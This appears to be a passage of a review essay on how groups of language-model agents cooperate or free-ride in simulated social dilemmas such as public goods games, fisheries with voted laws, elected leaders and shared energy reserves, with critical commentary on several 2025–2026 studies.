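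### When users copy whoever earns most

People may eventually use language-model agents to compete for shared resources on their behalf, and switch to whichever agent seems to do best. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe strategies for three games and then turn each description into code. In half the prompts they asked for a strategy that served the group, and in half for a selfish one. The code runs without calling the model again, so they could test groups of up to 256 agents.

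They then simulated 512 users, each with one model and one attitude. After playing several games, each user compared results with another at random and was more likely to copy the other's choice if that choice had earned more. The table shows where the population ended up. Welfare is the group's total reward, scaled from 0 percent (the lowest possible) to 100 percent (the highest).

| Game | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
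|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Averting a shared disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common-pool resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In the public goods game, the incentive to contribute shrinks as groups grow. The simulation doubles each contribution and divides it among all members, so a contributor gets back half of it in a group of 4 but only about 3 percent in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of cooperators by chance, and all-cooperator groups earn enough for other users to copy them.

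Learning here took place in the population of users, which became more selfish even though no model changed and each strategy was a fixed program. The agents could do little to prevent this. They could not talk to each other, and they knew only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, so they could not single out a free-rider.

### Choosing a group with sanctions

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) adapted the experiment in which people chose between groups with and without sanctions. Seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chooses a group and decides how many of its 20 tokens to put into that group's fund. The fund grows by 60 percent, and the members share it equally. In the group with sanctions, agents also have a separate allowance, and they can spend one token from it to give another member one token or take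 three away.

If all seven are in the same group, an agent gains about 15 tokens by keeping its 20. Six punishment tokens from the others would reduce its payoff by 18, turning the gain into a loss. In the table, free-riders are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Players | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Free-riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in the original experiment | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | Not reported |
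| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43% | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 30% |

The o1 and o3-mini models reason at length before they answer. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that such reasoning may undermine cooperation. The o1 results fit that conclusion, but the o3-mini results fit it less well because o3-mini contributed more on average when it reasoned more.

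At the highest setting, however, o3-mini earned only 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 it would have kept if nobody had contributed or punished. Its contributions alone should have earned each agent about 47.5 tokens, so sanctions must have destroyed roughly 10 tokens per agent in every round. The models without extended reasoning mostly avoided this loss by giving rewards, which only transfer tokens between agents. People in the original experiment punished more often than they rewarded.

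In a broader comparison, *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) tested 41 models with publicly available weights in six games. Models that reason before answering were about as cooperative on average as the others, though the margin of error is wide enough that there could be a modest difference either way. The free-riding may therefore be a trait of particular models more than a consequence of reasoning.

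Models did worst in the common-pool game. Ten players can each take up to 10 units from a pool of 100, and whatever they leave triples in value and is split equally among them. A player who takes a unit therefore gains 1 but loses 0.3 from the shared payout, while the other nine lose 2.7 between them. Play came close to the best outcome for the group only 0.5 percent of the time.

Letting players pay one token to take two from someone else did not help. In a statistical model of the results, play with sanctions was slightly closer to what selfish players would do, by about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. One reason may be that players could sanction only their own group of five, while five others drew on the same pool, a problem village fisheries also have with outsiders.

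### Elected leaders and voted norms

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added elections to GovSim. In most runs, eight agents share the resource for six cycles. Four are candidates whose prompts make them altruistic, prosocial, individualistic or competitive. Each candidate writes an agenda, and the other four agents vote. Every agent then sees the winner's agenda, which is not binding, when it decides how much to take.

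Across all the models tested, groups with elections earned 55 percent more than groups without leaders and survived more than twice as long. The table gives the results for GPT-4o when the prompt encouraged honesty.

| Group | Total harvest | Cycles survived (of 6) | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leader | 118 | 1.9 | 0.76 |
| Elected leader, average | 179 | 4.5 | 0.79 |
| Permanent competitive leader | 101 | 1.1 | 0.78 |
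| Permanent altruistic leader | 182 | 5.2 | 0.90 |
| Permanent prosocial leader | 221 | 5.8 | 0.97 |

A permanent prosocial leader did better than elections on every measure. Elections are still useful if nobody knows in advance which leader is prosocial, because voters mostly chose prosocial or altruistic candidates and often gave competitive ones no votes.

The comparison with leaderless groups is less convincing because the groups differ in more than the election. Half the agents in an election group are given characters in their prompts, and some of these agents take very little for themselves because they are prompted to put the group first. Picking the winner at random from the same candidates would show how much the voting contributes.

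In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) let agents vote on rules instead of leaders. Agents fish from a shared stock without being told how their effort translates into later payoffs. They can give up some of their own payoff to punish each other, and they can see how others are doing. At the end of each round, they propose norms in ordinary language and vote for one, which every agent sees in the next round.

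To separate the effects of voting and information about others' success, the researchers removed one or both. Groups with neither lasted an average of about 16 rounds out of a possible 50. Those with only the information lasted 18, and those with only the vote lasted 27. An agent that copies a successful neighbor may be copying someone who is overfishing, much like the users who copied high earners. Voting at least makes agents consider what everyone should do.

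Survival is an imperfect measure of restraint here, because a run also ends when the first agent starves. With a fast-growing stock, some groups that began with altruistic norms fished too little and starved. Gupta and colleagues isolated the effect of punishment only with simpler agents that followed fixed rules, not with language-model agents.

### Laws that agents wrote and rejected

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gives agents the power to make binding laws. Five agents share a GovSim fishery for 12 rounds, and each needs 7 units of fish per round. An agent that falls short draws on its savings and starves when they run out. Agents write laws as short programs that can limit catches, impose penalties, redistribute savings or remove a member from the group. The simulation tests each proposed law on a copy of the fishery and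 shows voters the results before they vote. If a majority approves, the law runs in every later round.

The main comparison used eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, with 40 runs for each entry in the table. A run succeeds if it lasts all 12 rounds without anyone starving.

| Fishery | Sustainable catch per round | Needed by five agents | Success without laws | Success with laws |
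|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75% |
| Declining | 32.5 by the end | 35 | 5% | 5% |
| Too small for everyone | 28 by the end | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws seemed to help when there was enough for everyone, although the difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. In the smallest fishery, 28 units is exactly enough for four agents, so the group could survive by removing one member early.

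Across the three fisheries, agents made 2,171 proposals, 17 percent of which would have removed someone whom the preview identified. Only 1.6 percent of these removal proposals passed, compared with 35 percent of proposed catch limits. In the smallest fishery, agents voted for their own removal 6 percent of the time and for removing only others 18 percent of the time.

Rehm concludes that the groups rejected laws that would have saved them, which was probably true in some runs, but many of the laws were poor. In the smallest fishery, 118 proposals identified who would be removed, and 91 of these removed two or more members at once, more than a well-stocked lake would require. When Rehm let a single agent enact laws without a vote, every proposed removal went through, yet only 15 percent of runs succeeded. The removals may have come too late. All seven runs in which the first removal came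 within the first three rounds succeeded, compared with one of six in which it came in round six or later. Rehm cautions that the groups that acted early may have been healthier to begin with.

Letting the agents reason at length also raised success in the smallest fishery to 27.5 percent, and every group that succeeded this way removed members. Starting the group with a treasury of 100 units instead raised success to the same rate. Five agents at the final sustainable catch fall 7 units short per round, or 84 over 12 rounds, so they could cover the gap by voting to share the treasury. Ten of the 11 successful groups with a treasury kept all five members.

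Votes on removal also depended heavily on timing. Rehm took one removal law from a run and changed when it would take effect. When it applied at once and the preview named the victim, 8 percent of votes were in favor. When it applied only in a later round, so that the preview showed nobody leaving, 55 percent were in favor. Two thirds of voters mentioned the removal when explaining their votes on the delayed version, so most had noticed it. Showing voters the full program instead of a summary lowered approval of both versions, but the delayed version still received more support.

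The trained agents in Harvest faced no such vote, because their beam could remove a harvester without anyone's consent.

### One program for every agent

A language model can also write the agents' policies as code before the game begins. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, one model writes a program that controls all ten agents in Clean Up, then revises it based on the results. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, rewrites the instructions, feedback and tools that the first model receives, and keeps the changes that improve a chosen measure of the group's welfare.

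When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the programs, the group's reward rose from 1.93 per step to about 3.2. The agents shared the reward more equally when the researcher model maximized the reward of the worst-off agent instead of the total. Equality was then 0.98 instead of 0.55, and the total was only about 1 percent lower. In every run with this goal, the researcher model added an explicit fairness mechanism, usually a rota that passed cleaning duty from one agent to the next. The worst-off agent then earned about 290 per episode, close to the average of 316.

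*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* attributes this cooperation to joint optimization, not to an equilibrium among selfish agents. As with the programs for Gathering, all the agents run the same code, so none can choose to skip its turn at cleaning. If one agent could switch to a copy with the cleaning removed, it could pick apples full time while the other nine kept the river clean. In the study of hundreds of agents, programs with selfish and group-minded strategies did play against each other, and the selfish ones took over in large groups.

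A shared program could still work as an institution if its users agreed to run it. They can read the program in advance, which is harder with a neural network. But they would also need a way to check that everyone was running the agreed version.

### Memory, wording or incentives

A model that spares the last fish might be drawing on training text about the tragedy of the commons. Gupta and colleagues hid the payoffs partly to guard against this, and the random rules in *OpenSocialJax* prevent a model from reusing a memorized solution to a particular map. A model could still recognize the kind of problem it faces, especially in *OpenSocialJax*, where the prompt includes the first world's name, "Clean Up", and a statement that cleaning helps everyone.

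Still, memory alone cannot produce cooperation. The models that emptied GovSim's lake in a month had very likely seen Hardin's argument many times in training, and the models that Kumar and colleagues tested did worst in a textbook commons. A direct test would compare two groups of agents given the same payoffs, with the situation described to one group as a fishery and to the other as something nobody has written about.

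Wording strongly affected how agents voted. Rehm asked agents in the smallest fishery to vote on a law that would remove them. Without an added note, 34 percent agreed. A note about duty to the community raised this to 91 percent, and a note about acting in their own interest lowered it to 2.5 percent. The same notes made little difference when fish were abundant, so the agents were also responding to the situation. At least 90 percent of voters reported an ethical concern whichever note they saw, so their stated concern predicted their votes poorly.

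Wording may matter less once agents have experience. In Gupta and colleagues' fast-growing fishery, the mixture of altruistic and selfish starting norms explained about 2 percent of the variation in how long groups survived, while the choice of model explained 28 percent. Those agents could revise their norms every round, whereas the programs that Willis and colleagues collected were fixed once written. GPT-5.4 Mini's programs for the public goods game cooperated in 67 percent of the situations tested when the model was prompted for group-minded strategies, and in 9 percent when it was prompted for selfish ones.

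*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) examines incentives by keeping the wording fixed and changing the resource. Four agents share an energy reserve, cannot communicate, and are instructed to maintain their own electricity supply. With each of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, the reserve stayed healthy as long as the agents' combined need was no greater than the most the reserve could replace in a round. When their need exceeded that amount by 10 or 20 percent, they drained the reserve.

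The researchers calculated that even self-interested users would have preserved the reserve if they valued each later round at 95 percent of the one before. They compare the agents' behavior to that of impatient optimizers. But the agents may simply have asked for roughly what they needed. When they needed 1.2 times the maximum replacement, they requested an average of 1.21 times the maximum over the first 12 rounds, although the figure ranged from 1.04 to 1.48 between models. Asking for what they needed would preserve the reserve when energy was plentiful and drain it when energy was scarce, even if the agents never weighed the present against the future. Preserving the reserve when energy is plentiful is therefore weak evidence that a model will show restraint.

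Claude Opus 5.5's behavior in *OpenSocialJax* is better evidence of a response to incentives. Its instructions were the same in both kinds of team, but it stopped sparing apples sooner when its rivals were other models that stripped every patch. It gave that as the reason in its notes, although a model's stated reasons may not be what drives its choices. Giving one agent's notes to another agent in a new orchard, where rivals show restraint, would show whether the second agent follows the notes or responds to how its new rivals behave.
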